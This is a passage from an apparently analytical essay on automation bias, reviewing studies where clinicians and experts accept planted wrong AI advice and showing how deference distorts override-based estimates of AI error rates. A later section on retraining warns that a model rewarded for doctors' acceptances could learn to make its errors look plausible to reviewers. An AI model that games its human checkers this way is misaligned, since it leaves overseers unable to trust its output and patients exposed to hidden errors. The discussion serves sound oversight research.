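Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures don't show how many radiologists would have been right without a suggestion, so we can't tell those who changed their minds from those who would have made the same mistake alone.

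This problem also arises with human advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

Omission errors are harder to find in a log, as are the rules that failed to fire. But some AI systems read every scan, so a scan they leave unmarked amounts to a finding that nothing is wrong. A radiologist who also reports nothing has in effect accepted that finding.

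A 2026 eye-tracking study suggests that this kind of agreement can be misleading. Ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

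### A trial with physicians trained to use AI

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians would do better if they knew AI's weaknesses. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critically evaluating a language model's answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

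Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. Participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so this gap of about 14 percentage points probably understates their effect. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the altered cases was about 29 points.

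The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken the course. As Sánchez points out, untrained physicians might have done even worse.

The physicians were also free to ignore the model, and only about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises new research for doctors. If a physician reached the same diagnosis as the model without opening its advice, they agreed independently, but a log that only compared final diagnoses would count this as acceptance. Recording whether the physician opened the advice would at least separate out these cases.

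### Answers given before the advice

A better way to separate agreement from deference is to ask for an answer before showing the advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, with 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. The participants diagnosed 21 photographs of children's eardrums, choosing from three diagnoses for each. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, with made-up AI suggestions that were right for 18 and wrong for three.

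| AI suggestion | First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| **Right** | Wrong | 784 | 746 |
| **Wrong** | Right | 148 | 174 |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

When the AI's suggestion was right, 3,632 final answers matched it. In 78% of these, the participant had already given the right answer on their own, so most acceptances of correct advice were real agreement. In the other 22%, the participant switched to the AI's answer. Some may have looked again and seen what they had missed, and others may have deferred.

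When the suggestion was wrong, participants gave up 174 of their 322 right answers, or 54%. The AI probably wasn't responsible for all of these changes, since people sometimes answer differently when they see the same picture twice. Even when the AI confirmed a right answer, participants changed it to a wrong one 9% of the time. The three photographs with wrong suggestions were also harder. Participants working alone had answered correctly 41% of the time on these, compared with 67% on the others, so they may have been less sure of their answers to begin with.

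The table also shows that deference wasn't the main reason for wrong answers. Of the 585 wrong final answers that followed a wrong suggestion, 411 (70%) came from participants who had been wrong from the start. (With three possible diagnoses, we can't tell how many of these answers matched the AI's.)

Wrong suggestions seem to have misled the most experienced physicians, although Hedman and colleagues conclude that they didn't. On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, these physicians' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%. Medical students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%, a similar drop in percentage points, but the students lost a larger share of their right answers.

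In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a real AI system, instead of invented suggestions, to look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of the arm and hand. The system had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Each of the 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers assessed three examinations. They gave an answer before seeing any AI output, another after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and a final one after seeing its diagnosis and stated confidence.

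| | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Students, AI right** | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| **Students, AI wrong** | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| **Qualified radiographers, AI right** | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| **Qualified radiographers, AI wrong** | 68.6% | 64.3% |

The only possible answers were "pathology" and "no pathology", so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the same answer as the AI. Across both groups, about 42% of final answers matched the AI's wrong diagnosis, but about 38% of first answers had already matched it before participants saw any AI output. In a log, participants would appear to have deferred to the AI's errors 42% of the time, although most of those who matched the AI had probably made the same mistake independently. The comparison is rough because participants gave first answers for single images and final answers for whole examinations.

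After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. Both groups trusted the AI less by the end, with average ratings falling by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

Wrong acceptances therefore have at least two causes. Some professionals defer to the AI's mistake, and others make the same mistake independently. In both cases the log doesn't record the AI's failure, but reducing deference would help only with the first.

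### How often professionals reject wrong advice

The highest catch rate in these experiments comes from intensive care. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation and could revise their doses. The researchers had written all the recommendations, of which four were safe and two proposed dangerously high or low doses.

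Festor and colleagues asked the physicians whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. But they also stopped 29% of the safe ones. There were twice as many safe recommendations as unsafe ones, so about 44 of the 107 they stopped were safe.

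Physicians who stopped a recommendation may still have been influenced by it. After seeing the AI's advice, physicians changed their own doses in 46% of cases. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician moved from their first dose towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. A physician could therefore reject a dangerous dose and still move towards it, but an override log would show only the rejection.

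The nurse also followed a script to try to change each physician's mind about one of the unsafe recommendations, mentioning the technology's benefits and legal issues. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, then accepted a recommendation they had wanted to stop. This suggests that most physicians can resist mild pressure from a colleague, although the simulation carried no real legal risk.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) found much less resistance. The study recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong, about fictional patients. After each answer, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

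Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). The rejections include 50 cases in which participants ran out of time. Without those, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones. They had good reason to be suspicious, since the AI was wrong more than half the time and they found this out as they went along.

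Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. After adjusting for other factors, their average rating was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations. So they seem to have had some sense of which recommendations were worse, but often accepted those anyway. Because Choudhury and colleagues didn't ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, we can't tell how often participants deferred and how often they didn't know the answer. Many nurses don't make this kind of diagnosis in their usual work.

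Experts outside medicine miss planted errors too. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts with teaching experience rate 12 educational videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts gave their own scores from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

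The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often: 29% of those that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising them 21% of the time after a planted error and 17% of the time after a correct score. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts often recognise bad output without acting on it. But an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change her own score. The cases where experts neither disagreed with the planted error nor revised their own score are more worrying, and must have made up at least 35% of the total (the 56% they didn't contest, minus the 21% they revised). A few of these experts may have given a similar score themselves. The rest left the AI's score unchallenged without adopting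 it. A log that counts every uncontested output as an acceptance, as in Tempest-Walters's original design, would make all of these cases look like endorsements.

The standard for these scores was also fairly weak, because one researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other. But Dong and colleagues got similar results when they used the experts' own average scores as the standard instead.

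### Professionals who resisted

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a real workplace, provides the best evidence that professionals can resist bad advice. It covers staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that the child would be removed from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

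Because of a software fault, the tool sometimes used incorrect data, such as zeros in place of a family's real history, so staff saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been. Staff investigated 66% of all cases the tool had flagged as very high risk, but only 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken flags, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

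They did even better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these decisions. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families in this range whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. There was little sign of omission errors, in which staff ignore a worrying call because its score is low.

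The staff had important advantages, though. They had heard the call themselves, they could look up the records the tool was misreading, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that people hired later might rely on it more. Staff also overrode about a third of all very-high-risk flags, and most of those flags may have been correct. The tool measures only one of the things staff have to consider, so a decision not to investigate doesn't always mean they thought the score was wrong.

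Dermatologists may also be hard to sway. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, but they relied mostly on their own judgment. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the participants and the task may explain the difference, since specialists were judging images in their own field.

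Some professionals distrust algorithmic advice even when it is better than their own judgment, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. An averse doctor's overrides are poor evidence that the AI was wrong, because she would override many correct recommendations too. But her acceptances are better evidence than most that the AI was right, since she is unlikely to have accepted anything just because the AI suggested it.

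### Why the results differ so much

The table below compares the studies. For Hedman and Dratsch, the figures for wrong advice are minimums, because a participant could reject the AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one.

| Study | What counts as a rejection | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Festor (intensive care)** | Would stop the treatment | 83% | 29% |
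| **Rainey (X-rays)** | Gave a different diagnosis | 58% | 37% |
| **Choudhury (mostly nurses)** | Rejected it or ran out of time | 50% | 16% |
| **Dong (teaching videos)** | Said they disagreed | 44% | 10% |
| **De-Arteaga (child welfare)** | Didn't investigate a flagged case | 43% | Under 34% |
| **Hedman (eardrums)** | Gave a different diagnosis | At least 25% | 22% |
| **Dratsch (mammograms)** | Gave a different rating | At least 20–46% | 18–20% |

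A high catch rate can mean that people are good at telling wrong advice from right, or that they reject a lot of advice of both kinds. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of correct advice rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people reject wrong and correct advice equally often, d′ is 0. The intensive care physicians were the best at telling wrong advice from correct advice, with a d′ of about 1.5. The video experts scored 1.1, the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study 1.0, and the radiographers 0.5.

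So the video experts were slightly better than Choudhury and colleagues' participants at telling wrong advice from right. They rejected less of the wrong advice because they were less willing to reject any advice. If the intensive care physicians had been equally reluctant and had rejected only 10% of the safe advice, the same d′ would give them a catch rate of about 59% instead of 83%. On this estimate, more than half of the gap between the physicians and the video experts comes from the physicians' greater readiness to reject advice. These calculations are approximate because they treat each group as one person.

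How researchers asked the question probably affected this readiness. Festor and colleagues asked physicians whether they would stop a treatment that was about to reach a patient, which invites caution. Dong and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed with a score, and those who were unsure could choose the middle of the scale, which didn't count as a rejection.

How well people recognise wrong advice depends partly on how obvious the errors are. The unsafe doses in intensive care were extreme, and the video experts caught large errors nearly twice as often as small ones. It also depends on whether people can check the advice. The hotline staff could compare the score with the call and the family's records, while a radiologist has little to check the AI's rating against except the same image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people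 defer more when an AI's output is harder to check independently.

Experience usually reduces automation bias, as the results from Dratsch, Rainey and Hedman suggest. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that the odds of this bias were less than a tenth as high among those with more training. But it used written descriptions instead of real scans, and such a large effect from so few people needs confirming.

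Whether the AI makes its mistakes on easy or hard cases also matters. In Hedman and colleagues' study, the wrong suggestions came with photographs that participants already found difficult. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on the easier examinations. Participants working alone got 62% of those right, compared with 49% of the ones the AI got right. This may be one reason the radiographers lost less accuracy when the AI was wrong. An AI that fails on the same cases as its users is especially hard to monitor through overrides, because the users will often agree with its mistakes without deferring to it.

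### How far these rates apply in practice

A hospital can't assume its own doctors would match the catch rates in these studies, partly because the AI in the experiments was wrong far more often than most systems in use. The error rate was about 14% of suggestions in Hedman and colleagues' study, 30% of test cases in Dratsch's, and 52% of recommendations in Choudhury and colleagues'. Participants who see that many errors have good reason to become suspicious. A doctor whose AI is wrong once in 200 cases will see long runs of good advice and may well have stopped checking by the time an error comes, so real catch rates could be lower.

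Researchers also tend to plant errors that participants have a fair chance of noticing. Dong and colleagues left out any that required knowledge from outside the video. Real AI systems can make mistakes that none of their users would recognise. One biology video in the same study said that DNA is copied during the first phase of meiosis, when it is actually copied beforehand. All 12 experts accepted this explanation as essentially correct, and only the AI detected the mistake. If the AI had made that mistake, the experts would probably have accepted it too.

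On the other hand, professionals at work often have more information than participants in an experiment. They can question the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone. Many participants in the X-ray study viewed the images on their phones, which radiographers would not normally do. These differences would tend to raise real catch rates. The hotline study shows that staff doing their normal work can compensate for some bad scores, but it covers only one workplace, and its standard was the score the tool should have shown, not the truth about each child.

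Experiments that last an hour also can't show what happens after months of use. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain some of the drop. But if using AI weakens people's skills, they will become worse at noticing its errors, and a catch rate measured when the system was new will soon be out of date.

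Disagreeing with the AI also had almost no consequences for participants in most of these experiments. They could reject its advice with a click or a different answer, and nobody asked them to justify the rejection to a patient or a court. The endocrinologist with the suspicious scan would have to justify hers to both if things went badly, so she might accept advice that she would have rejected in an experiment.

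## How deference changes the measured failure rate

When the endocrinologist accepts a suspicious scan result that she doubts, the log records one fewer override, but the AI is no more accurate. If many professionals do the same, the AI will seem to fail less often. The size of this effect depends on the AI's error rate (*e*), the professionals' catch rate (*s*) and their false override rate (*f*).

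### The formula

Wrong recommendations make up a share *e* of the total, and professionals override a share *s* of them. Correct recommendations make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and professionals override a share *f* of those. The override rate *r* is therefore:

*r* = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

Solving for the error rate gives:

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The formula requires professionals to override wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, so that *s* is greater than *f*. If the two are equal, the override rate doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong, and the formula divides by zero.

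Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Here the "disease" is an AI error and a "positive test" is an override. The test's sensitivity is *s*, and its specificity is 1 − *f*. AI developers also use the formula when one language model grades another's answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describe.

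### A worked example

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% of them are wrong. Doctors override 44% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones, as the experts who rated teaching videos did. Later, the doctors become more deferential and override only 20% of wrong recommendations and 2% of correct ones. The hospital then switches to a second AI, which is wrong 15% of the time, and the doctors defer to it just as much.

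| | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Errors accepted | False overrides | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First AI, less deference** | 100 | 44 | 56 | 90 | 134 (13.4%) |
| **First AI, more deference** | 100 | 20 | 80 | 18 | 38 (3.8%) |
| **Second AI, more deference** | 150 | 30 | 120 | 17 | 47 (4.7%) |

If the hospital counts overrides as failures, the first AI's measured failure rate drops from 13.4% to 3.8%, even though the AI hasn't changed. The second AI makes 50% more errors than the first, but its measured failure rate is about a third of the first AI's original rate.

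A reviewer who looked only at the overrides would not see that the number of errors doctors accepted had risen from 56 to 80. The overrides would seem to have become more reliable, because 20 of the later 38 (53%) marked real errors, compared with 44 of the original 134 (33%).

When experts defer equally to both AIs, the measured failure rates of 3.8% and 4.7% still rank the AIs correctly. But deference shrinks the real difference of five percentage points to a measured difference of less than one.

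### Correcting the override rate

With the right values of *s* and *f*, the formula gives the true error rate for every row of the table. For the first row, it gives (13.4 − 10) / (44 − 10), or 10%. But a hospital may measure *s* and *f* once and keep using them after its doctors have changed.

If the hospital applied the original rates to the later override rate of 3.8%, the formula would give an error rate of −18%. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result shows the assumed rates don't fit the data. A smaller change in deference is more dangerous because the answer can look plausible. If *s* fell only to 35% and *f* to 8%, the override rate would be 10.7%, and the original rates would give an error rate of 2%. The hospital might well believe the 2% figure, although the AI is still wrong 10% of the time.

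Small mistakes in *f* affect the estimated error rate much more than small mistakes in *s*, because most recommendations are correct. In the first row, using 11% for *f* instead of 10% lowers the estimate from 10% to 7.3%. Using 45% for *s* instead of 44% lowers it only to 9.7%.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The formula reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been several points higher. Most of the uncertainty came from the separate study that measured the test's accuracy, because that study included only 32 people without HIV. Testing more women in the survey would have done little to reduce it.

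Using one set of rates for two different AIs can also rank them in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this with AI judges instead of doctors. In one test on biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same rates put the wrong model ahead, and the result looked statistically convincing. Fiedler shows that the bias from such a mismatch is proportional to 1/(*s* − *f*). In the worked example, *s* − *f* falls from 34 to 18 percentage points as doctors become more deferential, so a mismatch of a given size would cause nearly twice as much bias.

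### Why more data doesn't help

Collecting more overrides can't correct for deference, just as it couldn't correct doctors' shared mistake about potassium. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that repetition cancels out random error but not bias. A hospital with 100,000 recommendations and deferential doctors would measure its 3.8% override rate very precisely without learning that the AI was wrong 10% of the time.

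*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that methods for training on imperfect labels often assume the mistakes are random or depend only on the true answer. For overrides, the second assumption would mean that doctors are equally likely to catch every wrong recommendation. But they catch some kinds much more often than others, just as the video experts caught large errors more often than small ones.

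Suppose half of the first AI's 100 errors are obvious and half are plausible, and doctors override 78% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the plausible ones. They also override 10% of correct recommendations. The overall catch rate is still 44%.

| | Number | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obvious errors** | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| **Plausible errors** | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| **Correct recommendations** | 900 | 90 | 10% |

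A second model trained on these records to predict which recommendations are wrong would instead learn to predict which ones doctors override. Even with unlimited data, it would give a plausible error the same 10% score as a correct recommendation. It would therefore warn doctors only about errors they already notice. It would also raise false alarms about correct treatments that doctors tend to avoid, which is how suppression bias begins.

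Now suppose the developer uses the alarm to fix all 50 obvious errors, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 5%. Doctors then override 5 of the 50 remaining errors and 95 of the 950 correct recommendations, so the override rate is 10%. If the hospital still uses the original values of *s* and *f*, the formula gives an error rate of zero instead of 5%.

In this example, the share of overrides that mark real errors falls from 33% to 5% as the AI learns from overrides, because this learning removes the errors that doctors are good at spotting. *Learning from Disagreement* predicts instead that the remaining overrides will concentrate on the AI's "genuine blind spots" and become more informative. That could happen if doctors had good information about those cases.

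### Reports written after seeing the AI's result

A hospital could compare the AI's result with the radiologist's final report instead of counting overrides. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that this approach is fairly common, partly because it is simple. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from the reports so that a computer can compare them with the AI's results across many hospitals.

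If the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report, though, the standard that the hospital uses to judge the AI depends partly on the AI's own result. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this *incorporation bias*. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study on whether scans could detect faults in shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if the neurosurgeon decided to operate, but the neurosurgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. Incorporation bias usually makes a test look more accurate than it is.

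In the worked example, if a report disagrees with the AI only when the radiologist overrides it, the second AI matches 95.3% of the reports although it is right only 85% of the time. The match rate is then just 100% minus the override rate. It can also understate the AI's accuracy, because correct answers that the radiologist wrongly overrides count as errors. With less deferential radiologists, the first AI would match 86.6% of reports while being right 90% of the time.

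Dong and colleagues' results show how much the standard can matter. The researcher who set the correct scores for their teaching videos had read comments from an AI system built on Google's Gemini. The study also tested a version built on a GPT model, and compared both versions with the experts' average scores from before they saw any AI output. The table shows how far, on average, each version's scores were from each standard on the five-point scale.

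| Version | Average error, standard set after reading AI comments | Average error, experts' scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| **GPT** | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The Gemini version was nearly twice as accurate as the GPT version by the first standard, but about equally accurate by the second. Part of Gemini's advantage may be real, since its comments identified some errors the experts had missed, such as the one about meiosis.

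*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect on 410 online workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York and chose which of 20 themes each one contained. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggestions and others did not.

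Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's answers against both sets of labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both wrong and missed labels. The same answers scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against those from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The first group found one theme, basing decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while the second found it in 19. These themes are fairly subjective, and online workers may follow suggestions more readily than doctors would, so the effect could be smaller for a clear medical diagnosis.

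Hiding the AI's result from the radiologist prevents incorporation bias, but the two may still make the same mistakes because they use the same image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the standard was an expert's reading of the same image the AI analyzed. If a lesion doesn't show up on the X-ray, the expert and the AI will both miss it, and the study will count the AI as correct. One family of commercial products found 92% of lesions when the standard was readings of the same X-rays, but 48% of affected teeth when another team used 3D scans as the standard. The two studies differed in other ways too, so the standard may not explain the whole gap.

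The values of *s* and *f* also depend on the standard used to judge the AI's answers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with help from a deliberately imperfect AI. The students rejected 48% of the AI's wrong answers and 27% of its right ones, according to the labels that came with the images. Those figures became 65% and 15% when a new panel of a radiologist and two trainees set the standard. Much of the change came from leaving out 23 images that the panel considered too uncertain to classify. The panel members often disagreed, so it isn't clear that their standard was better. But a hospital could get quite different error rates from the formula depending on which standard it chose.

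### Reviewers who saw the same advice

Having several doctors review each recommendation may not correct for deference. Some statistical methods can estimate how reliable each reviewer is from how often the reviewers agree, without knowing any of the right answers. But the standard versions assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they have all seen the same advice.

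In the worked example, a recommendation accepted by one of the less deferential doctors has a 6.5% chance of being wrong (56 out of 866). If five such doctors all accepted the same recommendation and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 1%. But if half of the wrong recommendations are plausible ones, which each doctor accepts 90% of the time, the chance is about 5.3%. Adding more doctors would barely reduce it further, because they accept plausible errors as readily as correct recommendations.

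Shared advice can also make labels look more reliable than they are. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, all five workers agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they had no help, and with 38% when the software highlighted those labels in advance. Some of that agreement came from the suggestions everyone had seen, yet researchers often treat agreement as a sign of good labels.

Agreement among the experts in Dong and colleagues' study also rose after they saw the AI's scores, from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI helped the experts judge more consistently. They may be right, since the experts' average error also fell. But it fell by 0.14 points when measured against a standard set by a researcher who had read the AI's comments, and by only 0.05 to 0.10 points against standards based on the experts' original scores.

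A second AI may not be a very independent reviewer either. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels scored 0.62 when compared with GPT-4's, but only 0.44 when compared with those of people working alone. The two models evidently agreed on some interpretations of the themes that people didn't share.

People can also share a bias without seeing any AI advice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on a medical labeling platform that varied how many positive cases appeared among the images workers got feedback on. It found that the frequency of positive cases can bias workers' labels, and that combining more labels doesn't always correct this. Doctors reviewing an AI that is rarely wrong could be biased in the same way.

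### Retraining on accepted recommendations

A developer can also train the next version of the AI by rewarding it whenever a doctor accepts its recommendation. In the example with two kinds of error, doctors accept 22% of obvious errors, 90% of plausible errors and 90% of correct recommendations. The training would therefore reward the AI as much for making an obvious error plausible as for correcting it.

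| | Errors among 1,000 recommendations | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Original AI** | 100 | 134 |
| **After correcting the 50 obvious errors** | 50 | 100 |
| **After making those 50 errors plausible** | 100 | 100 |

The last two versions have the same override rate, but one makes twice as many errors. Which one the training produces could depend on which is easier to learn. Learning to give a more confident explanation may be easier than learning to find the right treatment.

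*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI judges. A model that can consult a judge throughout training has repeated chances to exploit the judge's mistakes. Doctors respond much more slowly than an AI judge, but a company that retrains its model on each month's acceptances gives the model a new chance every month to exploit the doctors' mistakes. A fixed set of labels is easier to audit, though systematic errors may still be hard to find.

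*Learning from Disagreement* weights all doctors equally in the first weeks. It acknowledges that acceptances from doctors who approve nearly everything then count as much as careful ones, which pushes the AI towards whatever it already recommends. The paper suggests looking for doctors whose responses hardly vary. That would find some doctors who don't check the AI's work, but also some who have good reason to trust it.

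*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term *model feedback loop* for cases where a model's training data depends on decisions that people made using its earlier predictions. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues warned that such a loop could make models more confident in their own mistakes. They had 18 clinicians mark medical terms in patients' notes, some of which software had already marked. The clinicians corrected wrong labels, but they were less likely to add terms when the software had filled some in. A model trained on those notes could learn to leave the missing terms unmarked.

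*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) simulated an extreme case in which nobody checks the AI's output, so *s* and *f* are both zero. Models trained on AI-generated medical records gradually stopped mentioning rare but serious findings, such as a collapsed lung. The rate of falsely reassuring reports tripled to 40%, and physicians judged the records clinically useless after two rounds of training. Doctors in real hospitals catch some errors, so the decline there would probably be slower.

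The Mayo Clinic already collects data that could create this loop. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms in use there. For four of them, radiologists can accept the output, reject it or send it for correction. For three algorithms that outline parts of the body, the clinic keeps the corrected outlines to help develop future models. If a specialist fixes one part of an outline but overlooks a mistake elsewhere, the next model could learn the mistake as correct.

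Cook and colleagues don't compare the corrected outlines with ones that specialists drew from scratch, so we don't know how many of the AI's mistakes remain. Nobody seems to have measured this in a working hospital system, and doing so would take time. For one algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, the median turnaround was 19 minutes with the AI's outline and 44 minutes without it.

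Older records may offer some protection. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on feedback loops in healthcare, which found that retraining a model on all of a hospital's historical data worked more reliably than updating it with recent data alone. This may be because the older records include decisions doctors made before they had the AI's advice.

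## Selective labels and the outcome nobody sees

Deference can distort both overrides and acceptances. Another source of evidence is the outcome, such as whether a borrower repays or a defendant turns up for trial. In the first version of his framework, Tempest-Walters relied on outcomes to catch errors that experts had accepted and to keep experts' biases from becoming entrenched. But in many settings, the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

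### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Selective labels* are outcomes that we observe only when someone makes a particular decision. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, the court never learns whether he would have missed the trial if released.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the problem as a difference between two probabilities. Let Y be the outcome, X the information on file, and D the decision, with D = 1 if the decision reveals the outcome. A developer wants to know P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome for anyone with that file. The data give P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability for people with that file whom a judge chose to release.

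The risk of missing trial among defendants a judge releases can be very different from the risk among all defendants with similar files. Imagine 100 defendants with identical files. Sixty of them come to the hearing with a relative who promises to bring them to the trial, and the judge releases those 60. Six (10%) miss the trial. She detains the other 40, of whom 16 (40%) would have missed it. The court's data show a risk of 10%, but the risk for all 100 is 22%. An AI trained on these data would recommend releasing people whom the judge had good reason to detain, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

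D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. He could compare a model's recommendations with the loan officers' past decisions. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. If the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. The same gap appears when officers see the AI's advice before deciding:

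| AI recommends | Officer's decision | Logged as | Does the bank see whether the borrower repays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | Approve | Acceptance | Yes |
| **Approve** | Refuse | Override | No |
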